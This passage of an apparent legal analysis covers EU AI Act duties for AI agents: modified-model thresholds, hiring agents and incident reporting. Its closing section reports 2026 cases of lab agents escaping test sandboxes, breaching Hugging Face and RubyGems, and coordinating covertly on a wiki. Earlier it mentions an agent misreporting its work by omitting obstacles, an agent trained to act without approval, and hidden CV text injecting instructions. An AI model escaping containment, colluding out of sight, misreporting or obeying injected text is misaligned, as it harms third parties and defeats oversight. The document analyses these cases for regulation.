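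If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, so the customer must also notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. It must give notice within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends.

The guidelines limit the documentation duties to the modification but don't repeat that limit for the duties on systemic risk. The European Commission's general FAQ is more favourable to the customer, because it describes the obligations for significant modifications as documenting the changes and the new training data. The customer could also cite recital 109, which applies that limit to model providers' obligations in general. Still, it would be hard to test only the modification for a risk such as cyber offence, because the new training interacts with the model's original abilities.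 The customer could probably reuse the developer's test results where it can show that they still hold.

The customer can argue in its notification that the modified model is no longer among the most advanced. This might work if heavy training on one task had damaged the model's other abilities. The customer can't rely on its safeguards to support this argument, and the duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

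Crossing the compute threshold would probably also change who supervises the agent. The start-up would then provide both the model and the system, so the AI Office would presumably take over from the national authorities, subject to the exceptions in Article 75. A mistake about the compute could be expensive, because the Commission can now restrict access to models and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

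### Building on open weights

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. The start-up could run such a model on its own servers, train it as much as it liked and stop depending on a developer's API. Downloading the parameters wouldn't change the start-up's status. The company that developed and uploaded the model would remain its provider, and the one-third test would apply to the start-up's retraining as usual.

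The start-up may, however, lose its right to documentation, because providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't have to prepare it for customers. These providers must instead publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations.

Many downloadable models don't qualify for this exemption, because the Commission excludes licences that forbid commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users. If the start-up modifies a model enough to become its provider, and sells access to the modified model only through a paid agent, it can't claim the exemption for that model either.

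The coding company Cursor, which has since renamed its product Grok Build, is a real example. In March 2026, it confirmed that its Composer 2 model was based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. By that figure, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the original training, or about nine times the Commission's threshold.

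Composer 2.5, released in May, uses the same base model. Creeta reports in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* that Cursor, in its launch graphic, attributes about 85% of the total compute to its own training. That is nearly six times the compute used to train the base.

Cursor may not have counted compute as the Commission does. If the original model doesn't have systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changes in the parameters, which could exclude part of the reinforcement learning. But Composer 2 would fall below the threshold only if less than a ninth of the compute Cursor used for it counted. On these figures, the test makes Cursor the provider of a modified model if it sells the agent in the EU, though the Commission might take other facts into account.

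One of those facts is who carried out the training. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot describes the training as Cursor's, although Cursor used a platform hosted by Fireworks AI under a commercial partnership. Renting out the machines probably doesn't make Fireworks the provider, since the Act's definition of a provider also covers a company that has a model developed for it.

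Cursor might also argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose, but this argument looks weak because the final guidelines count code as text and don't include coding models among their examples of narrow models. According to Hacker and Holweg, the draft guidelines treated models that can only code as too narrow to be general-purpose. Hacker and Holweg disagree, because software for hospitals, banks and cars involves very different tasks and risks.

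Composer 2.5 may even be above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because the total includes the compute used to train the base model. If the base accounts for 15% of the total, the total passes the threshold once the base took more than 1.5×10^24 FLOP. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the model uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token. By the Commission's approximation, applied to those 32 billion parameters, the base would reach 1.5×10^24 FLOP after about eight trillion training tokens. That seems quite possible, since one of the Commission's own examples is a far smaller model trained on 36 trillion tokens.

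Cursor says it is training its next model, a much larger one, from scratch with SpaceXAI, so it won't need the one-third test for that model. It is unclear which of the two companies is the provider.

### Models whose makers exclude the EU

A customer can also become a model provider without training anything. Suppose a US developer supplies a model to a US start-up, which builds an agent on it and sells the agent in France. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market once the agent is, and normally treats the developer as the model's provider.

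The Commission instead treats the start-up as the model's provider if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in systems intended for the EU. The licence terms could therefore matter more than the amount of fine-tuning in determining who the provider is.

The limit on a modifier's duties doesn't apply to the start-up, because it hasn't modified anything. The start-up would apparently have to document the whole model and summarise the content used to train it, which it probably can't do without the developer's help. If the model has systemic risk, Article 55 applies as well. Most start-ups would do better to choose another model.

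The start-up could challenge this interpretation, because Article 3(3) requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed, and the start-up did neither. But if neither the developer nor the start-up is the provider, Europeans could use the model without anyone having a provider's duties. The Commission's interpretation avoids that result, but it fits the definition poorly.

### What the test gets right and wrong

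The main advantage of the one-third test is that a company can apply it before training. The company knows how many chips it will rent and for how long, so it can stay below the threshold if it doesn't want a model provider's duties. Requiring every customer to prove that its fine-tuning made no significant difference would be much more expensive, particularly for small companies.

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It expected few modifications to meet the test at first and described the test as mainly forward-looking, but Composer 2 appears to have met it easily within eight months.

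The compute proxy can cover fairly harmless changes and miss important ones. A company that spent more than a third of the original compute teaching a small model Finnish would have to document the change. The start-up could use little compute to fine-tune its agent on sessions in which nobody asked for approval, and the agent might then stop asking before it edits a live website. The start-up would have no new duties, although the retailer would have good reason to care about the change.

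Hacker and Holweg point to research on "emergent misalignment", in which a small amount of fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. They would keep the compute threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured check for serious new risks. A customer would become a provider if it exceeded the threshold or if the check found such risks. Their approach could cover scaffolding in extreme cases, such as a system prompt that tells the model to produce hate speech or a search tool connected to a nuclear regulator's files.

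This would catch cases that the present compute test misses, but the customer would lose much of the certainty that makes that test useful. The customer would also have to assess its own modification, and a careless assessment will probably find no serious risks. A short list of changes that always require a check, such as removing refusals or training an agent to work without approval, might be easier to enforce.

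Under the present test, only the original developer has Article 55 duties for a model that a customer has fine-tuned lightly. The Commission justifies moving those duties to the customer when fine-tuning exceeds the threshold on the ground that the developer can't reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk. But the effect of light fine-tuning can be just as hard to foresee. A developer that runs its own fine-tuning service can inspect the customer's examples and test the result, but one that has published the model's parameters may never learn that a customer retrained them.

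## An agent used to screen job applicants

The retailer in Lyon now needs twelve shop assistants and has 800 applications. The agent that repaired its checkout page can also read CVs, look up applicants online, write a script that scores them and email the people it rejects. The model and the scaffolding are unchanged, but the AI Act treats this use as high-risk. The duties in Chapter III will apply to it from 2 December 2027, and who must meet them depends largely on how the seller has described its product.

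### Which hiring tasks are high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, if EU safety law requires an outside body to assess them. Article 6(2) covers the uses in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including education, policing and employment. Point 4(a) of the annex lists recruitment and selection, in particular placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

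A system's intended purpose determines whether it falls under Annex III. Article 3(12) defines that purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation.

Under Article 6(3), a provider can still exempt a system with an Annex III purpose if the system only does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
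- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment

The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict how well they will work. Ranking applicants by suitability is clearly profiling. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

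The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, give many examples from recruitment. The table applies them to tasks the retailer might give its agent.

| Task | Status under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rank applicants or label them "high fit" | High-risk | It evaluates candidates, even if a recruiter can override the result |
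| Search professional networks and draw up a shortlist | High-risk | It filters who gets considered |
| Run background checks and give risk scores | High-risk | It influences who advances, and it is profiling |
| Decide which qualifications a job needs and write the description | High-risk | It affects who can succeed |
| Write the description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications | Exempt | It is a narrow procedural task |
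| Organise CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | It doesn't assess anyone |
| Schedule interviews | Exempt | It is purely logistical |
| Help an applicant tailor a CV | Outside point 4(a) | The applicant controls it, not the employer |

According to the European Commission, human involvement has no effect on whether a use falls under Annex III. It can only help to show that the system's task is minor enough for the exemption. The start-up therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by having a recruiter approve each rejection, although it will need some similar human oversight to comply with them.

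Splitting the work among several small agents doesn't help either. If one agent extracts skills from CVs, another compares them with the job description and a third invites the best ten applicants, the Commission would assess all three as a single system. Paragraph 75 of the draft applies this approach to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90 seems to go further and deny the exemption to anything that is part of an agentic system. Paragraph 75's rule is more sensible. Read literally, paragraph 90 would make a harmless interview scheduler high-risk because an agent runs it.

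The European Commission had planned to publish its guidelines on high-risk AI systems in February 2026. According to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the consultation on the draft was open until 23 July. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The final guidelines won't be binding. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which sets out when another company takes over the original provider's duties.

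### The start-up sells the agent for hiring

If the start-up advertises its agent as a recruiting assistant, the start-up is the provider of a high-risk system under the Act's ordinary definition, and the retailer is the deployer. The company that developed the rented model isn't the provider of a high-risk system, because it supplied a model and Article 6 classifies only systems as high-risk.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, reaches the same result in a different way. In Schnurr's example, a company builds a CV-screening tool on someone else's general-purpose system, accessed through an API. The company becomes a provider under Article 25(1)(c), which applies to anyone who changes the intended purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk.

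The route affects what help the start-up can claim. Article 25(2) gives a new provider a claim to assistance from the previous provider of the *system*, so a company that rents only a model has to rely on other provisions. An API that comes with its own browser and filters might count as a system, and the start-up could then try to use Article 25(2) as well.

The retailer can also become the provider, perhaps without realizing it. Under Article 25(1), it becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. It also becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification", a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

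In one of Schnurr's cases, a retailer buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. It later feeds the system attendance and performance records to evaluate employees for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. These changes are probably a substantial modification. It is much less clear whether using the system for all vacancies, or lowering the shortlist cut-off with a setting the vendor provided, would also count as one.

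The start-up can influence whether its customers become providers through what it covers in its initial assessment. If it assesses the agent for every job in a shop and a wide range of cut-offs, customers can change those settings within the assessed range without becoming providers. A narrower assessment is cheaper, but customers who go beyond it may become providers.

The start-up might also have to assess the agent again after its own updates. This could happen if switching to a new model significantly changes how accurately the agent ranks people and the earlier assessment didn't anticipate the change. Schnurr wants routine updates not to trigger a new assessment, but suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one.

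### The employer turns a general agent to hiring

The retailer might instead use the developer's own agent, which the developer advertises for any work done at a computer. The head of personnel uploads the 800 applications and asks for the best 30.

DLA Piper (2026) sets out an argument for making the retailer responsible. Under this argument, the user of a general-purpose system determines its specific use, so the user defines the intended purpose and may take on a provider's obligations. But Article 3(12) refers to the provider's intention, and the Commission's draft starts from what the provider has written.

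Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. This applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. That description easily fits an agent that reads and compares documents.

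On this reading, the developer has been selling a high-risk system all along, and the retailer is only a deployer. Article 25(1)(c) doesn't make the retailer a provider, because it applies only to systems that have "not been classified as high-risk". If the developer never classified its agent as high-risk, the two companies could argue about whether "classified" refers to the developer's decision or to the correct classification under the Act.

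Under paragraph 12, a general agent sold without exclusions would be high-risk for marking exams, scoring borrowers and assessing asylum applications as well as for hiring, and the seller would have to show that it was fit for all these uses. This is hard to reconcile with a footnote elsewhere in the draft, under which a tool for evaluating tenders isn't high-risk merely because it could in theory evaluate a self-employed person.

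The Commission's reading is persuasive when a seller promotes its agent for all office work, since that is a statement about intended purpose, but less so when the seller describes a few ordinary tasks and never mentions hiring. Either way, the reading applies equally to the start-up if the start-up sells a general agent instead of a recruiting assistant.

Employees may also gradually start using a general assistant for high-risk purposes. Schnurr describes personnel staff who rank candidates by hand but use a general assistant to summarise CVs, and sometimes to compare candidates' skills and experience. Under the Commission's draft, converting files or sorting degrees into standard categories counts as preparation, while assessing how well someone fits the job does not. A summary could fall on either side of this distinction, because one that leaves out an applicant's best job may influence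 the recruiter as much as a low score would.

Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many employers into providers of high-risk systems. The paper was written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, but the warning would apply equally to a small shop.

An agent may be put to a high-risk use that nobody chose. The retailer could ask its agent to clear a shared inbox that happens to contain 200 job applications, and the agent might answer the promising ones and reject the rest. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to this, because the purpose emerges from the agent's own behaviour. Paragraph 75 of the draft doesn't solve the problem, since it also depends on an intended purpose. A careful seller could make its agent stop and ask whenever it comes across job applications.

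### The developer's terms forbid hiring

A provider can keep its general agent out of the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses, but a sentence in the terms of service may not be enough. According to the European Commission, the exclusion fails if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning effectively promotes the excluded uses. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) advises providers not to promote high-risk uses in their marketing, contracts or instructions unless they mean to sell a high-risk product.

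A developer has probably not excluded hiring if its terms forbid it but it publishes a customer story about a supermarket's faster recruitment, or supplies the agent with a template for comparing candidates. A ban on hiring decisions "without human review" doesn't exclude hiring either, because it allows hiring with a reviewer, and having a reviewer doesn't change the classification. The draft doesn't require the agent to refuse hiring tasks, though a refusal would be good evidence that the developer meant what it wrote.

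If the exclusion is effective and the retailer screens applicants anyway, Article 25(1)(c) makes the retailer the provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* shows what happens to the developer under the amended text. It stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must normally cooperate closely with the new provider. The Digital Omnibus made this duty more concrete. Where relevant, the developer must now supply:

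- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The retailer gets none of this under Article 25(2) if the developer has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The retailer would then have a provider's duties for an agent it didn't build, including writing technical documentation for scaffolding it can't inspect. It would probably be in breach of its contract as well. For most employers, the only realistic choice would be to stop using the agent to screen applicants.

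Schnurr points out that the Act doesn't settle where such a restriction must appear or whether the developer must back it with technical safeguards. The test for avoiding high-risk status may also be stricter than the test for refusing help. A sentence in the terms might be clear enough for Article 25(2) even if the marketing still makes the agent high-risk. The developer would then remain the provider, and its right to refuse help would be of little use.

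The developer may never find out about any of this. Schnurr finds no direct duty on customers to tell the original provider about a modification, and doubts that a company with many API customers could monitor everything they do.

### Written agreements with the model's developer

The start-up that sells a recruiting assistant built on a rented model has a better claim under Article 25(4). That provision requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. According to DATUREX's *Recital 88*, these suppliers have an important role because their products and services become part of the high-risk system.

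The original paragraph covered suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes, but didn't name models. In March 2026, *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that European Parliament negotiators had provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models. The final text adds "AI model" to the list, so the paragraph now clearly covers the model's developer (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

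Article 25(4)'s requirement for a written agreement exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components, but not developers of free and open-source general-purpose models. It's hard to see how the requirement would work for a model that anyone can download without contacting its developer.

Article 25(4) has no opt-out for companies that forbid high-risk use. Schnurr, writing before the final text, found it unclear whether a company that had forbidden such use under Article 25(2) could still owe help under Article 25(4). Lawmakers then amended both paragraphs but kept the opt-out only in Article 25(2), which suggests that a ban on high-risk use doesn't remove the duty to help under Article 25(4). The retailer that became a provider against the developer's wishes could try this argument.

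The developer could reply that it doesn't have to help with a use its contract forbids. It could also decline to supply companies that build hiring agents, since the paragraph doesn't expressly oblige it to accept them as customers. The start-up should therefore get the developer's agreement before building the product.

Even then, the developer will usually have more bargaining power and can probably write most of the terms. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such contracts, though the sentence that provides for them still mentions only suppliers of tools, services, components and processes.

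### What the start-up can't do alone

The duties in Chapter III are the same for both sellers. The Omnibus didn't amend the articles on risk management, logging, human oversight or accuracy, but it lets small companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation. A provider of a hiring system assesses its own compliance without an outside body. It has little official guidance for this because, according to the European Parliament's research service, only one of the planned harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

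The start-up can handle most of the logging and human oversight by itself. It needs the developer's help with the training data and with keeping the agent's performance stable, and it can manage other risks only partly on its own.

Article 9 requires a continuous process for identifying, evaluating and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. One obvious risk is that the agent marks down applicants who took time off to raise children. The start-up can test for this with pairs of invented CVs that differ only in a two-year career break. If the scores differ, the start-up can hide employment dates from the model, but only the developer can investigate and correct the cause inside the model.

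The Omnibus added Article 4a, which allows providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, but only when other data won't do. One condition is that no other party may access the data. A start-up that tests its agent on real applicants and sends their sensitive data to the developer's API seems to break this condition, while a developer that tests its own agent can keep the data in-house. The start-up could keep the ethnic labels on its own servers and send only the CVs, but a CV can also reveal someone's origin.

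Article 10, on data, is the hardest requirement for the start-up to meet. If a high-risk system involves training a model, its provider must use training, validation and test data that meet quality criteria, including an examination for bias. The start-up has never seen the data used to train the rented model, and the documentation under Annex XII describes it only in general terms. The start-up could argue that Article 10 covers only data it uses itself, such as test CVs. If the article also covers the model's original training data, the start-up can't comply without the developer's help. The developer might struggle as well, since it would have to show that training data taken from much of the internet is suitable for a system that screens applicants for shop assistant jobs.

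Logging is easier. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can trace how it worked and spot risks. The start-up's scaffolding can record every CV the agent opened, every tool it used and every score it gave. It can't record what happens on the developer's servers, such as a filter that changes an answer, so the start-up needs the developer to identify the exact model version with each response.

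Under Article 14, people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The start-up can build these controls, but a recruiter who sees only a list of thirty names can't oversee the 770 rejections. The agent could also show a sample of rejected applicants with its reasons, though the reasons a model gives may not match how it arrived at a score. The start-up would need the model developer's help to investigate that inside the model.

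Other failures of oversight are within the start-up's control. Suppose 40 of the 800 CVs are scanned images that the agent can't read. A model with GPT-6.2's tendency to not mention obstacles might rank the other 760 applicants and present the result as a ranking of all 800. Ordinary software can count how many files the agent read and warn the recruiter if it missed any.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and the instructions must state its accuracy. The start-up can compare the agent's rankings with those of experienced recruiters, though recruiters can be biased too. The results apply only to the model tested, so the start-up needs notice before the developer replaces or withdraws that model.

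An applicant could also hide white text in a CV telling the agent to rank it first. The start-up can strip out hidden text and limit what the agent is allowed to do, but it can't train the rented model to ignore such instructions. Under the Omnibus, a system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act now counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, though this doesn't show that its rankings are accurate or robust.

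### Who can leave the burden to others

If both companies sell their agents for hiring, they have the same duties, although the developer can meet several of them more easily. If both properly exclude hiring, neither has those duties. The two companies have different duties when the developer excludes hiring from its own agent but still rents its model to companies that sell hiring agents.

The developer then earns money every time the start-up's agent reads a CV, without being the provider of a high-risk system. It must give the start-up documentation about the model and whatever help the two agree on under Article 25(4), which is far less than Chapter III requires of such a provider. The start-up can't divide its business in this way, so it has to take on the provider's duties if it wants to sell to recruiters.

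There is a reasonable case for this result when the agent's provider specialises in hiring. Such a company should know more about employment law and discrimination than a company that trains general models, and it can test its agent on the kinds of jobs its customers advertise. The case is much weaker for a general agent whose developer formally forbids its use in hiring but does not prevent it. Staff who already use the agent for other work will probably give it CVs too. Their employer may then become the provider of a high-risk system, and nobody is clearly obliged to help the employer understand it.

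## Agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 and who had to report them

If the start-up's hiring agent causes serious harm after December 2027, the start-up will have to report it to a national authority. Until then, the only reporting duty in the AI Act that matters much for agents applies to companies that make models with systemic risk. In 2026, several of these companies disclosed that their agents had reached other organisations' systems during testing or training. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act required them to report these incidents.

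### Two reporting duties

Under Article 55(1)(c), the provider of a model with systemic risk must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The report goes to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission said that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

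Article 73 sets the equivalent duty for AI systems. It applies only to providers of high-risk systems, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains. They must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The article can't have much effect until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. Businesses that use high-risk systems will then also have to report them to the provider and the authority.

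Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 makes this rather abstract definition more concrete, for instance by defining serious harm to health. But all four results are harms that have already happened. An agent could break into a company's servers, read some files and leave without clearly causing any of them. The Code's Safety and Security Chapter addresses this by setting a separate reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

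| What happened | Deadline in the Code, for models with systemic risk | Deadline in Article 73, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate category |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |

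Under the Code, the time limit for reporting an incident starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. The signatory must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. These deadlines aren't law, so a signatory that reported a breach after eight days could still argue that it had reported "without undue delay", but it would need a good explanation.

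Suppose the start-up's agent is repairing the retailer's checkout page in Lyon when it gets into the payment company's server and deletes thousands of customer records. The start-up doesn't have to report this under the AI Act because its agent isn't high-risk. The developer of the rented model must report it if the loss is serious enough and the developer learns that its model was involved. Data protection law may also require the companies that hold the records to notify a different authority, usually within 72 hours.

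If the developer's own agent did the same thing, the developer would still have only the one duty, as the provider of the model, but it would probably hear about the incident from its support staff within hours. If the start-up's agent did it, the developer might have to learn of it from the newspapers. The Code asks signatories to look for incidents in places such as media reports and social media, and to tell companies that build on their models how to report one. But the start-up doesn't have to use that channel, and it may not want its supplier and competitor to know what happened.

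### What the model developers disclosed

In the best-known incident, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026, it didn't know which model the agent used. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agent had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

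On 21 July, OpenAI said that the agents were its own. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes what the company disclosed. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had turned off the safety filters that normally block such work. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI hadn't released. They were supposed to stay in an isolated environment but, apparently without being told to, they got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

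Later that month, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Euronext, European officials told reporters that both developers had informed the Commission before going public. The officials expected more information from both and left open whether they would follow up more formally.

An earlier incident became public only in September. RubyGems is a public registry from which programmers download software packages for the Ruby language. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported researchers' findings that OpenAI's agents had flooded the registry with 2,000 packages in May and tried to steal API keys. *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that nobody could open a new account for four days from 12 May and that the registry's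 operator deleted over 500 malicious files.

OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they did so only to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to gather public information. It said it couldn't confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not formally reported it. OpenAI had formally reported the Hugging Face breach.

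Whether this breached the Act depends partly on whose account of May is right. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes the missing report as one the Act required. Euractiv is more cautious, noting that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be, and suggests that OpenAI may read the duty fairly narrowly. If agents tried to steal keys from a registry that many software projects depend on, "a serious cybersecurity breach" seems a fair description. If they only uploaded junk while looking for a way onto the internet, the four-day suspension still took up somebody's time and cost them money, but it's harder to call that serious harm to property.

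Another case is close to the lower limit of the definition. OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for about two months in the spring, wrote roughly 18,000 posts there and used it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI had treated the episode as misalignment, meaning that its models behaved in ways it hadn't intended, but had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident.

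News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the EU. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that it had, but would not say when. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. Both outlets seem to rely on the same remarks by Regnier, so one of them may have misunderstood which incident the report concerned.

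In either case, none of the Code's deadlines clearly fits. Nobody stole anything from the wiki, and no one has shown measurable harm. A regulator would badly want to know that a company had found its agents coordinating on somebody else's website, but that coordination isn't itself one of the harms in Article 3(49). For now, therefore, the developer decides how to handle most incidents that cause no damage. In mid-September, OpenAI announced an internal framework to speed up reporting of misalignment and disclosed several more cases with it.

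Independent researchers uncovered both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents. The Next Web points out that the wiki case escaped all the monitoring then in place, and that a system that relies on the provider noticing first works poorly when the provider doesn't notice. The Code's deadlines have the same weakness, because they start only when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. A provider that monitors its agents badly can therefore meet every deadline and still report an incident months after it happened, though it might be breaching its duties to monitor its models and keep them secure.

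On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares reports that the model treated the access as part of the exercise, so the incident looks more like a poorly scoped test than an escape, although the companies had not agreed to take part. Google has signed the Code, so the five-day deadline would apply if this was a serious breach involving a model that the Act covers.

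American law requires less reporting than the AI Act. Arnold and Llerena examined the incident reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois and found it far from clear that any of them covered the Hugging Face breach. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, and the highest threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Fortune (2026), writing about the wiki, likewise reported that no US legislation required disclosure but that the AI Act might. The EU's rules are therefore probably the strictest that these companies face, though it is unclear exactly where they start to apply.

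### From information requests to possible proceedings

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests weren't accusations, and most recipients had no known incident to explain. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

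The safety questions covered how providers secure their models, allow independent testing and monitor the models after release. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, gave the Act's scientific panel more detail. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

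On the same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of the Euronews report.

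If the company gives a vague answer to an informal question, the AI Office can only ask again. But the Commission can fine the company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, without having to prove that the original incident broke the law.

The Commission later asked both companies for more information. According to a spokesperson's account summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

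Whether an incident had effects in the EU matters legally as well as politically. A systemic risk under the Act must have a significant impact on the EU market, so an intrusion into three American companies would be a weak example. The Commission could reply that the same model, with the same tendencies, is sold in Europe, but its case would be stronger if one of the victims were an EU company.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Commission spokesperson's reply that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' answers. The Commission had not announced any proceedings by 6 December. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company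 had broken the Act.

### Whether the Act covers testing before release

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development activity on a model or system from the Act before it is placed on the market or put into service. OpenAI and Anthropic were both testing when their agents broke into other companies' systems.

Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release and the duty in Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models already on the market. The most demanding tests of a model's abilities usually take place before its release, so on this reading the reporting rules don't apply at the stage when some of the worst accidents are likely to happen.

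Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation, built around terms such as "placing on the market". Gori told Soares that such a law is hard to apply to a model that nobody sells but that has interacted with real systems. Similarly, a car maker's duty to recall a faulty model does not obviously apply to a prototype that left the test track and hit somebody.

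The Commission takes a much broader view. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model". It considers that lifecycle to start with the large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, and to last until the provider retires the model.

Parts of the Act support the Commission's position. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale or use. The duty to notify the Commission of a model above the compute threshold can also arise before training ends. These provisions would make little sense if a developer had no duties until it released the model.

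Still, the Commission can't simply ignore Article 2(8), which applies to the whole Act. One way to reconcile the provisions is to exempt models that never leave the laboratory, but require providers, once a model is on the market, to be able to show that they dealt properly with the risks of developing it.

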